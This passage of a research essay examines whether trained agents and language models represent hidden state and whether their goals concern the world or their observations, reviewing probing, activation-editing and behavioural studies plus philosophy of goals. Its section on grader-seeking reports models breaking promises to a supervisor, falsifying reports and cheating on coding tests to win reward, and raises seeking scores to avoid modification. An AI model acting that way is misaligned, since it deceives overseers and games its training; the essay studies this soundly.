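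The probes were also more accurate in the transformers that had learned to predict colours. Since an edit can only be as accurate as the probe it uses, these transformers may have followed the new cube more often partly because the edits encoded it more accurately. The smaller cube has only nine possible moves, so a badly disrupted network would sometimes choose a good move for the new cube by chance. A comparison with random edits would help show how often this happens.

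The researchers also trained the transformers further with a reward for solving the cube. Across 41 transformers with different amounts of training on cube states, those with more accurate cube representations tended to improve more. The correlation was 0.80 for the smaller cube and 0.35 for the larger one. Without the seven transformers with the least accurate representations, it rose to 0.94 and 0.84. So an accurate representation of the cube seems to help a network learn from reward, though this doesn't show what the network's goal is.

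In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that simulate Atari games instead of playing them. Both learn to predict the next frames, which lets developers train agents on simulated experience. Linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout fairly well from both ($R^2$ of 0.85 and 0.81). Zhang reports edits only for IRIS, made by shifting the activations in one layer along the direction the probe had found. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96.

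This is weak evidence that IRIS uses the ball's represented position, because pushing activations further in almost any direction will change a network's output more. Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit put it. The ball's position is also visible in the current frame, so it isn't hidden state. Its velocity is hidden, but Zhang didn't probe for it. Even if an edit moved the predicted ball exactly as intended, it would show only what IRIS represents, not whether it has goals, because a simulator doesn't choose between outcomes.

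### Memories of things out of sight

Some experiments interfere with an agent's memory of something it can no longer see. In *μVLA* (2026), a robot sees a coloured cube for a few steps, then an empty table, then several cubes from which it has to pick the right colour. The robot succeeded 94% of the time with its recurrent memory and never when the researchers set that memory to zero. This shows that the robot needs its memory, but zeroing it probably removed more than the colour. If there are five cubes to choose from, as the task's name (RememberColor5) suggests, a robot that had forgotten only the colour should still be right one time in five. It would be more informative to replace the memory of a red cube with the memory of a blue one and see whether the robot picks the blue cube.

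Wijmans and colleagues copied a blind agent's memory into a second agent, replacing the second agent's own. The copy helped the second agent travel the blind agent's route, including in reverse, so it can't have been just a list of moves to repeat. But they copied the whole memory at once, so the experiment doesn't show which part of it the second agent used.

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* describes more selective edits to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. The researchers found subnetworks that could perform the task with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters, then used them to change the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%. This seems to edit the network's parameters rather than a value in its memory, so, like retraining, it could change what the agent prefers as well as what it remembers.

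*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023) also describes interventions on recurrent agents in T-shaped mazes, but these force the agent to take certain actions during training and don't edit its memory. The results could still help someone choose a target for an edit. In one environment, the agent moves around a ring of ten locations, nine of which look the same. In the best type of network, memories mostly clustered by location, whichever way the agent had moved to get there. One could move the memory from one cluster to another and check whether the network's predictions change to match.

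A study of language-model agents comes closer to testing hidden state. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, told two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. The first observation lists which files are locked. Later messages report that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so the model has to work that out from the history.

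When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning in writing, it often failed to use information it could report correctly. It could report almost perfectly whether a file was locked if the lock hadn't changed since its state last appeared in the history. Yet 106 of its 112 attempts to move or delete locked log files involved such files. In another test, a correct table of every lock appeared just before the command, and 32 of the model's 101 attempts still targeted locked files.

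They also edited the activations. They took two histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, and copied activations from the "locked" run into the "unlocked" run. Let $x$ be the log-probability that the model moves the file. The share of the difference that the copied activations account for is then

$$R = \frac{x_{\text{patched}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}{x_{\text{locked}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}$$

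For Qwen3-8B, copying the activations at earlier positions in the history gave an $R$ of up to 0.57. When asked whether the file was locked, the model relied mostly on the activations at the question itself. Its answer and its action therefore depended on different parts of the input, so an edit that changes what the model says about a lock might not change what it does.

Exchanging the model's written reasoning had a larger effect. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 cases when the file was unlocked and in none when it was locked. With reasoning written for the "unlocked" history, the model moved the locked file in 43 cases. Okcu and colleagues also found that the action followed the transplanted reasoning. But the reasoning contains conclusions about what to do as well as beliefs about the locks. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about the lock,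 the model's decision changed in one case. As in Sokoban, the successful edit may have worked by changing the plan.

### Changing the treasure without changing the picture

Even a perfect edit to the model's representation of a lock wouldn't show whether its goal is about the world or about its own observations. Moving a locked file fails, so a model whose only goal was to avoid seeing failed commands would also leave the file alone. To separate the two kinds of goal, we have to change the represented hidden state while keeping the model's expected observations the same, and then change the expected observations while keeping the represented state the same.

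The maze with the picture room allows this if we make two changes. The room now contains real treasure in some episodes, and it is dark in some. When it is lit, the agent receives the treasure image whether or not the treasure is there. Notices at the start say whether the room contains treasure and whether it is lit. The agent reads the notices and an "up" sign that is right 80% of the time. At the junction, we edit its activations to produce each of four combinations:

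| Represented as containing treasure? | Image expected in the room? | Agent that wants to be at the treasure | Agent that wants to see the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | picture room | picture room |
| Yes | No | picture room | upper arm |
| No | Yes | upper arm | picture room |
| No | No | upper arm | upper arm |

The upper arm is always worth 0.8 to both agents, and the picture room is worth either 1 or 0. The agent's actual history is the same in every row. If its choices follow the first column, its goal is about the treasure, and if they follow the second, its goal is about the image. An agent that uses only its record of past observations, as the history-based twin does, would make the same choice in all four rows, as long as the edits don't change that record.

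That last condition is hard to meet. The network might store just the notice and infer what the room contains only when it has to choose. Editing the stored notice would also change the choices of the history-based twin. To avoid this, we would have to find a value that depends on several kinds of evidence about the room, edit it, and use probes to check that the record of the notice hasn't changed. If a single value serves as both the record and the belief, there may be no difference inside the network between the two descriptions of its goal.

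If the treasure and the image always appear together in training, the network may have a single variable for both, so we can't edit one without the other. But if we reward the agent for choosing the treasure over the image, we train in the preference we want to test. To avoid both problems, we could first train the network's memory by prediction, in mazes where the picture room sometimes has a scale that registers treasure but not pictures. That would encourage the network to track both. Next we would reward the agent only in mazes where treasure and image go together, and finally test it in the picture room without the scale. Its choices would show which of the two the reward had taught it to seek.

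We would also have to check that the edit changed a belief and didn't just make the room more attractive. If the agent now represents the room as containing treasure, its other decisions should change too. For example, if we bring back the scale and let the agent bet on the reading, it should bet that the scale will register treasure.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this. Bush and colleagues have the right kind of agent and most of the controls, but their task has no hidden state. Mouseli and Moayedi's file system has hidden state and would need only a small change. Their commands for locking and unlocking files already return just "ok". If the command for moving a file also returned "ok" even when it failed, and the episode then ended, the model would predict the same reply whether or not the file was locked. If editing the model's representation of the lock then changed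 its choice, the predicted reply could not explain the change. However, the model is instructed to leave locked files alone, so this experiment would show whether it can pursue a goal about hidden state that it was given, not whether training on reward alone would produce one.

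## Acting on what is out of sight

To edit an agent's representation of a lock or a hidden box, researchers need access to the network's activations and must know which ones to change. For a behavioural test, they only need to change something the agent can't observe and check whether it acts accordingly. Such tests can show whether an agent keeps track of hidden state, but they can't distinguish a goal about the world from the history-based goal that leads to the same choices.

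### Searching behind a wall

Object permanence is the understanding that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022) tests agents for it with tasks that draw on experiments with children and animals. In these tasks, the agent has to reach a reward, such as a green ball, in a simulated 3D arena before time runs out.

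In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) used three kinds of task from this set. In the cup task, a reward falls into one of three walled areas, which the agent can enter by a ramp but can't leave. In the grid task, the agent watches from the top of a ramp as the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. In the rolling task, the agent has to stay still while a reward rolls from the centre of the arena to one side and disappears behind a wall. Each task has a control version in which the reward stays visible, for example because the walls are transparent or the holes are shallow.

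An agent could solve the cup and grid tasks by going to the place where it last saw the reward. To rule this out, some rolling tasks include a blackout that begins while the reward is still equally far from both sides. When the lights come back on, the agent has to infer the reward's location from the direction it was rolling or from which wall could hide it. An agent could also solve many rolling tasks by going behind the largest wall, but that strategy fails in the cup task, where the walls are equally wide, and in the grid task, which has no walls.

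The researchers trained five agents with PPO and five with DreamerV3, each on a different mix of tasks. They compared these with agents that moved at random, 30 children aged four to seven, and a hand-written agent with no memory. The hand-written agent approaches any reward it can see, avoids danger zones and walks around walls. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by the two DreamerV3 agents that did best overall and by the comparison groups.

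| | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Rolling, visible | Rolling, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Dreamer 3 (no training on hidden rewards) | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer 4 (some training on hidden rewards) | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| Hand-written agent | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

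The children did about as well with hidden rewards as with visible ones. Dreamer 3 matched them on the grid when the reward was visible but passed only 6% of the tests when it was hidden. Choosing a hole at random would succeed 8% of the time even with 12 holes, so the agent may often have stopped heading for any hole once the reward disappeared.

Most of the other low scores are weaker evidence, because many of the agents could barely play. Dreamer 3 had trained on the basic tasks, which involve no hidden rewards, but passed only 18% of them, while the random agents passed 34%. Dreamer 5 had the most training but passed under 2% of all tasks. None of the agents trained for more than 10 million steps, compared with 250 million for the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied. So the study shows that these agents lacked object permanence, but not that reinforcement learning can't produce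 it.

An agent could also score well without representing where the reward is. The hand-written agent passed 49% of the hidden rolling tasks without remembering anything. Even an agent that did as well as the children might have learned a rule based on its history, such as "go to where the reward disappeared, or, after a blackout, to the side it was rolling towards". This rule requires memory, but not a representation of where the reward is now. One could test for it by swapping two cups in full view after the reward falls into one of them, provided the agent never saw a swap in training. Passing this test would be good evidence that the agent tracks the reward, though an agent that only wanted to see something green would also search for the reward.

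### Taxi routes and detours

An agent may track hidden state well in familiar situations and lose track of it in unusual ones. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a taxi's location as the hidden state. The researchers generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and trained transformers to predict the next direction, such as "east" or "north". The transformer receives the start, the destination and the directions so far, but never the current intersection, so it has to work that out from the earlier turns.

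One transformer trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks through the city. On new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes could identify the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

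Vafa and colleagues argue that choosing legal moves is a weak test of whether a model represents the state. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no representation of the board.

They therefore used two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the transformer allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. This test resembles the constancy standard. The distinction test checks whether the transformer allows the right continuations after routes that lead to different states. A transformer that aliases those states will fail it. The transformer trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for compression, and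 the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The random-walk transformer had nearly perfect scores for distinction, while the other two scored below 0.4.

The compression scores are less damning than they look. The transformer counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. A pair of routes fails if the test finds any continuation that the transformer allows after one route but not the other, so a low score could come from many small disagreements. Some disagreement might even be correct for the transformer trained on altered street lengths, which scored 0.05. The route so far gives evidence about which streets are currently slow, so a good predictor could expect different turns after two routes to the same place.

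The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map of Manhattan implied by each transformer's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when real ones couldn't explain a route. The map for the random-walk transformer contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over their neighbours. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so the transformer's errors aren't just occasional slips. The transformer may sometimes misrepresent its location and continue the route from the wrong place, which would force the algorithm to add several false streets in a row.

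In the last test, the researchers sometimes replaced the transformer's chosen direction with a random legal one, always leaving a route to the destination. The table gives the percentage of valid routes for different probabilities of such a detour at each turn.

| Trained on | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
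| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes averaged about 38 directions, judging by the size of the training data. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of these routes would contain at least one. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour seems to have been enough to make most of the affected routes fail.

The first two transformers probably failed because their training data contained few routes with a wrong turn. They fail the reach standard described earlier. The random-walk transformer was trained on plenty of wandering routes and handled them well. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a transformer trained on synthetic games handled forced moves but one trained on championship games did not.

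The random-walk transformer, whose reconstructed map was impossible, still completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were replaced at random. An incoherent reconstructed map therefore does not reliably show whether a network can navigate. The map depends on how the reconstruction algorithm accounts for the network's mistakes, and the network need not contain anything like it.

A learned rule over histories remains a good explanation of how the first two transformers behave. They may continue a list of directions the way such lists usually continue, using a location estimate that works only for typical routes. But their failures don't show that they lack the goal of reaching the destination, since a tourist who gets lost after one wrong turn can still want to get back to the hotel.

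Two later studies change the training objective instead of the routes. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look up old directions whenever it needs them, so training it to predict the next one does little to make it summarise where it is. They add a second task, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next input. They prove that if the transformer does both tasks perfectly, its final-layer state contains everything from the history needed to predict the rest of the sequence. In practice, the extra task improved compression. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) pursues the same aim on the taxi routes by training the transformer to predict several steps ahead. The incoherence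 is therefore at least partly a result of how the original transformers were trained.

### Orbits without forces

In the study that also tested Othello models with random labels, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. A single position doesn't reveal a planet's velocity or the masses involved, so these are hidden state. The transformer's predictions were accurate, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

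The researchers then trained the transformer further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton's law, this is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the transformer's predictions. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. When they gave a comparison model the true positions, velocities and masses, the same program found the correct law every time.

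The comparison is somewhat unfair. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer's input reveals very little about the planet's mass. Even a model that applied Newton's laws perfectly couldn't calculate the force accurately from that input. But the input does reveal the planet's distance from the sun, so the lack of information about mass doesn't explain why the formulas omit distance.

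Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the original study encoded positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random initial vector, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, since a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the vectors with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the transformer couldn't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

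They fixed this by using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the transformer learned depended on how much history it could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continued along the curve, as Kepler might have done. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newtonian forces.

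The ellipse-fitter is a clear case of a learned rule over histories that predicts as well as a model of the forces. It still takes account of hidden state, because the size and shape of an orbit are also facts about the world that no single position reveals. Failing to find forces in a network therefore shows only that the network doesn't represent hidden state in Newton's terms.

The difference would matter to an agent that could act. It could meet a planet at a certain point by knowing only the planet's ellipse. But to push the planet into a different orbit, it would need to predict how a force changes the planet's motion, and the old ellipse isn't enough for that. The maze-runner needs the same ability when it decides whether to pull the lever.

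### What the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models act on their beliefs about a hidden fact, namely what an automated grader rewards. During reinforcement learning, the grader scores a model's answers. If it rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a model that tries to get a high score will behave the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and watched whether their behaviour changed.

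They did this by training the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version, the documents describe a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe models acting on these preferences, since a model might simply imitate them. If $R$ is the rate at which the model uses single quotes, the measure of how far it sides with the grader is

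$$R(\text{grader: single, leaders: double}) - R(\text{grader: double, leaders: single})$$

The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences because models generalise from one party to another. In early trials with documents about only one party, a model trained to please company leaders also adopted preferences the documents attributed to EU law, because it inferred that the leaders would endorse them.

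To check the method, the researchers first trained models to please a known party. A model trained to please the grader chose one way of building lists 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred it and users preferred another than when those preferences were swapped. The method worked less well for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had also leaned towards the grader.

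The researchers then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with EU law or with the preferences of users or company leaders. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward siding with the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

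In the task with the most striking results, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain editing tool, but can't finish its work without using the tool. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
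| Late version of o3 | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Results were similar on a second task, in which the model can falsify a report. Models trained to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader. The average difference on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to the picture-room test, in which a developer makes the agent falsely believe that the room contains treasure. The model doesn't see the grader's preferences during the task, yet its behaviour follows the invented preferences, which are false. A fixed rule over the history of the task can't explain this, because that history could be the same in both conditions.

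However, the documents might have changed the rule. After long training on graded coding tasks, a model may associate such tasks more strongly with graders than with users or company leaders. It could then have learned "in tasks like this, use single quotes" from the documents without predicting what the grader would do. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, which is also closely associated with coding, but they haven't done so. They do show that the trend extends beyond ordinary programming to tasks where the model writes code during an ethical conflict.

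Another possibility is that later versions are better at recalling the documents, and they do mention them more often in their reasoning. The researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the model had correctly recalled a party's preferences, and the average gap still grew. But this left very few cases for the early version, at most 1.1% on each of the ten added sets of tasks. Overall, the simplest explanation for the results on quotation marks, list-building and broken promises is that the model does what it thinks the grader rewards.

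"Get a high score from the grader" can be a goal about a hidden part of the environment. A language model's score need not appear in anything it reads, because the training process can use the score to adjust the network after the model has finished its answer. The model can then achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, by contrast, has an observation-level goal, since it gets its utility from the reward it observes.

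The experiment doesn't establish that goal either. The model's goal might instead be to see a message that its work has passed, or to write the kind of answer graders like, whatever the score. It might also have some other goal and seek high scores to stop its developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

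One could adapt their method to distinguish some of these goals. Suppose the documents describe two submission systems. The first displays full marks for every answer but records a zero, and the second records the true score without displaying it. A model that wants to see full marks should choose the first system, and one that wants a high score should choose the second. A model that wants to avoid modification should also choose the second, if it believes that training uses the recorded score. A model that only wants to have written the right kind of answer has no reason to prefer either.

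## If an agent does not track hidden state, are its goals only about observations?

The language models in the grader experiments had beliefs about something they never saw. Many trained agents are much simpler. Suppose we move the sign in the maze to the junction, so that the agent sees it while choosing an arm. The sign is still right 80% of the time. We then train a network with no memory, and the developer rewards it for reaching the treasure, which it never sees. The agent learns to turn the way the sign points. Its average reward is 3.18, the same as for an agent that remembers a sign from the start of the corridor.

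Nothing in this network keeps track of where the treasure is, so it's tempting to say that the agent can't want to be there. The argument goes like this:

1. A goal about something can guide an agent's actions only through the agent's representation of that thing.
2. This agent represents nothing beyond its observations.
3. A goal has to guide the agent's actions, or it isn't the agent's goal.
4. Therefore, the agent's goals are about its observations.

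If the argument worked, researchers could learn what kind of goal an agent has from probes and edits alone.

### Goals without representations

People often say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20°C, although a simple one contains little more than a switch and a metal strip that bends as it warms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends this way of talking. When we take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, we assume that a system has beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what is rational given them. Dennett thinks that if this works reliably, the system really has beliefs and desires. Once we find that it works for a system, we interpret some of the system's internal states as representations because of the part they play in its behaviour.

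Dennett doesn't think that everything that behaves as if it had a goal has one. A lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is, but attributing that desire to it doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate, but it's unclear what its goal is about, because the same mechanism would control the water level if we connected it to a float in a water tank.

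Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets a camera that can spot shivering people, and enough geography to work out that if it is in Winnipeg in December, it is probably somewhere cold. It also learns to buy fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the device would do equally well. Eventually only one interpretation remains in practice, although others are always possible in principle.

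If Dennett is right, there may be no definite answer to what a poorly connected agent's goal is about, but this doesn't make the goal about observations. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger find it strained to describe a thermostat's goal in terms of the room, or in terms of its internal states and actions together, partly because the thermostat responds only to the temperature right around its sensor. But they can't choose between describing the goal in terms of observations and describing it in terms of internal states, since each sensor reading goes with exactly one internal state.

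*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of Dennett's idea. To attribute beliefs and a goal to a system, one specifies an environment the system supposedly takes itself to be in and an event that counts as success. The attribution fits if no other behaviour would make success more likely in that environment. The system doesn't have to observe whether it has succeeded, so its goal can be about the world, not only about its observations.

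McGregor and colleagues prove that every system fits some attribution of this kind. If the system is deterministic, under at least one attribution its behaviour is the only optimal one. We can suppose that the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it ever acts differently. They suspect that such attributions are rarely if ever useful, and acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet include a way to judge which attributions are better than others.

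In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests a way to choose. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and probably no single physiological mechanism covers just those behaviours. Saying "it wants food" therefore unifies facts that would otherwise look unrelated. By this standard, the thermostat hardly qualifies, because the bending strip explains everything it does. The memoryless maze-runner doesn't qualify either, because "it turns the way the sign points" covers all its choices.

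One can also attribute goals by looking at how the agent came about. On Papineau's theory of desire, the maze-runner would want to reach the treasure whatever its network contains, because that is what the developer rewarded. (This assumes that such a simple network can have desires at all.)

A critic could reply that these descriptions only help an observer summarise what an agent does in familiar conditions. If we hold a candle under the thermostat's sensor, the thermostat will let the room freeze. We can keep the description by adding that the thermostat believes the room is as warm as its sensor, but we know to add this only because we understand the mechanism. Training history has a similar weakness, because two networks trained with the same reward might behave differently, with one entering the picture room and the other staying out.

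This is a good reply, but it supports only the premise that an agent probably has to represent something, at least roughly, before a goal about that thing can reliably predict what the agent will do in new conditions. The argument needs the stronger premise that every useful description of a goal requires a representation, which doesn't follow.

### What an agent without memory can represent

An agent that does not track hidden state may still represent more than its observations. The Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so it has no hidden state to track, but its plans for the boxes guide its moves. Xu and Hubinger point out that in many toy environments each state produces a different observation, so an agent's goal could equally well be about states or observations.

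An agent can also infer hidden state from its current observation. For example, if a sign and a sound at the junction both set the value that determines which way the maze-runner turns, the network seems to represent the treasure's probable location, even though it doesn't carry that information forward in time.

The agent may not even need to carry the sign's information internally, because the environment can store it. Suppose the corridor were wider, with a sign at the start, and the agent could see which wall it was next to. It could walk along the left wall after an "up" sign and the right wall after a "down" sign, then choose an arm according to the wall. Its position would serve as its memory of the sign, and a probe of its activations early in the corridor would recover the sign simply because the agent can see the wall.

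A failed probe is weak evidence that an agent represents nothing. The first linear probes of Othello-GPT failed because they tested for black and white discs, while the network represented whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A transformer may also compute the treasure's location only at the junction, in which case a probe applied earlier would fail. If a network has no memory, earlier observations can affect its decision only through the environment, but it may still infer hidden state from the current observation.

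A network's weights can also contain information about the world that its activations don't vary with. Suppose there is no sign, and the treasure is in the upper arm in 80% of training episodes. The network learns to always take the upper arm. A probe can't read which arm the treasure is in from the activations, because they are the same in either case. But the weights still depend on where the treasure usually was in training. If it had usually been in the lower arm, the network would have learned to go there.

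The blind agent in Cifuentes's theorem is a more demanding case, because it always receives the same observation but must know how reliable the lever is to choose well among its goals. Such fixed knowledge can be enough to choose well on average, but it doesn't let the agent respond to where the treasure is in a particular episode. If someone moves the agent to a maze where the treasure is usually in the lower arm, it will still go to the upper arm.

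### The best policy may need no memory

Let us now grant that an agent tracks no hidden state. It may still be doing exactly what a world-directed goal recommends, given what it can see. For an agent that acts once, after receiving observation $o$, the best action is the one that maximises

$$E[r(s,a) \mid o] = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, r(s,a)$$

If we add the picture room to the junction, each exit has the same value as it had for an agent with memory, because the sign is now in view. An agent without memory that wants to be at the treasure should therefore take the upper arm after an "up" sign. No goal about its current observation alone would lead it to do this.

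When an agent acts more than once, it may have to choose at random, because it can't tell whether it is in one place or another that looks the same. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of a classic problem about this, the absent-minded driver. In the usual version, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits to get home, but can't remember at an exit whether there has already been one. Getting home is worth 4, taking the first exit is worth 0, and missing both is worth 1. If the driver continues past each exit with probability $p$, the expected value is

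$$4p(1-p) + p^2$$

The expected payoff is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. A driver who always continues gets 1, and one who always exits gets 0. If getting home were worth 10, the best probability of continuing would be 5/9. The best policy therefore depends on how much each destination is worth, even though both exits look the same. McGregor and colleagues show that no set of beliefs attributed to this driver updates from one exit to the next by their version of Bayes' rule. Even so, the driver's policy is the best memoryless policy for a goal about where the driver ends up.

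In another of their examples, the best policy is to always take the same action. On the first step, an agent either succeeds and enters environment X or fails and enters environment Y, and it can't tell which has happened. From then on, succeeding takes action A in X and action B in Y. If the agent's goal is to succeed at least once, it should always take B, even if there is a 90% chance that it is in X, because if it is in X, it has already succeeded. So the agent needs no memory and no estimate of which environment it is in.

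In the three-state environment that Cifuentes describes, an agent that acts at random eventually reaches the third state, while a deterministic agent without memory never does. The third state has its own observation, so the agent's goal could be to receive it. If all three states looked the same, an agent that acts at random would still reach the third state, and training that rewards reaching it would still favour acting at random over repeating one action. A goal about observations can't explain this preference, because every policy would produce the same observations.

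That gives us little reason to say the random agent wants to reach the third state. It would eventually reach the other states too, so it would have behaved the same way if we had rewarded one of those. The absent-minded driver is a better example, because changing the value of the outcomes changes the best policy. But in both cases, the agent's failure to track hidden state is no evidence against a world-directed goal, because an agent with that goal but no memory could do no better.

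### Ruling out the treasure leaves other options

Even if we could rule out goals about the world, an agent's goals needn't be about observations, because they could be about actions. Xu and Hubinger's twitch-bot has no sensors and only one internal state, and its only goal is to twitch. The maze-runner's goal can't be about its actions alone, because the agent turns up in some episodes and down in others. But its goal could be to turn the way the sign points, which is a goal about actions where the required action depends on an observation.

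Xu and Hubinger also describe an environment with a single switch, which an agent can toggle or leave alone. If an optimal agent always toggles the switch, its goal can't be only about the switch's position, unless it is indifferent between the two positions. An agent that wanted the switch on would stop once it was on. We can therefore rule out a goal about the environment's state, but this doesn't show that the goal is about observations, because the agent may simply like toggling.

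An agent that doesn't track hidden state may also have no goals. The argument's premises imply at most that any goals it has are about observations. A maze-runner that follows signs out of habit is consistent with those premises, but its habit doesn't show that it has a goal about observations.

The same premises also make it hard to attribute goals about observations to the agent. Suppose the agent wants to see the treasure image. At the junction, that image is still in the future, and the network's only input is the sign. If the network has no model that predicts observations, it doesn't represent the image any more than it represents the treasure. The standard that rules out the goal "be at the treasure" then also rules out "see the treasure image".

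An agent does not seem to need predictions to have a goal about its observations. A thermostat, for example, compares its current reading with a set point and acts until they match. Such devices are the best case for the argument, but the maze-runner has no stored image of treasure to compare with what it sees. Whether an agent has a goal about its observations depends on mechanisms like the set point, so we can't infer such a goal from its failure to track hidden state.

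### Behaviour as the control of perception

Perceptual control theory extends the account of the thermostat to all purposeful behaviour. In *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) argues that organisms control what they sense rather than what they do. For example, a driver keeping a car in its lane adjusts the steering to offset the wind, so the steering varies while the view of the road stays nearly the same.

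Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, sets out the mathematics. Let $r$ be the reference signal, which specifies what the system is trying to perceive, and $p$ its perceptual signal. The system's output is $O(r - p)$. This affects some variable $q$ in the environment, along with a disturbance $d$, and the system perceives $q$ through its sensor:

$$q = F \cdot O(r - p) + d, \qquad p = I q$$

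Here $O$, $F$ and $I$ are constants. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G r + I d}{1 + G}, \qquad G = IFO$$

If the gain $G$ is large, $p$ stays close to $r$ and $q$ stays close to $r/I$, whatever the disturbance. The system therefore holds the outside variable steady only as long as its sensor stays the same, as Powers also states. If a thermostat is set to 20°C and its thermometer starts to read 10% too high, the reading will stay at 20°C while the room settles at about 18.2°C.

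This is a serious argument that the thermostat's goal is about its reading. Marken says the same of a pilot, who controls the displayed values of pitch, roll and yaw. What happens to the aircraft is, in Powers's term, an "objectivized side effect" of controlling those perceptions. Marken agrees that such side effects can be extremely important in practice, but thinks we have to find out which perceptions the pilot controls to understand how the pilot works.

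Powers also gives a test for finding what a system controls. We guess a variable, disturb it, and see whether the system cancels the disturbance. If a soldier is holding one arm straight down, a sideways force of one kilogram should raise it by about 30 degrees. If it moves by only one degree, the soldier is probably controlling its position. When the soldier points at a passing helicopter, the arm moves steadily, but its direction continues to match the line of sight to the helicopter. On Powers's account, a higher-level control system is changing the reference signal for the arm.

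The test can also show that an agent is not controlling a particular variable. When a rat presses a lever for food, it also changes the current in the apparatus. If the experimenter leaves the circuit open and delivers the food another way, the rat does nothing to restore the current, so it wasn't controlling the current.

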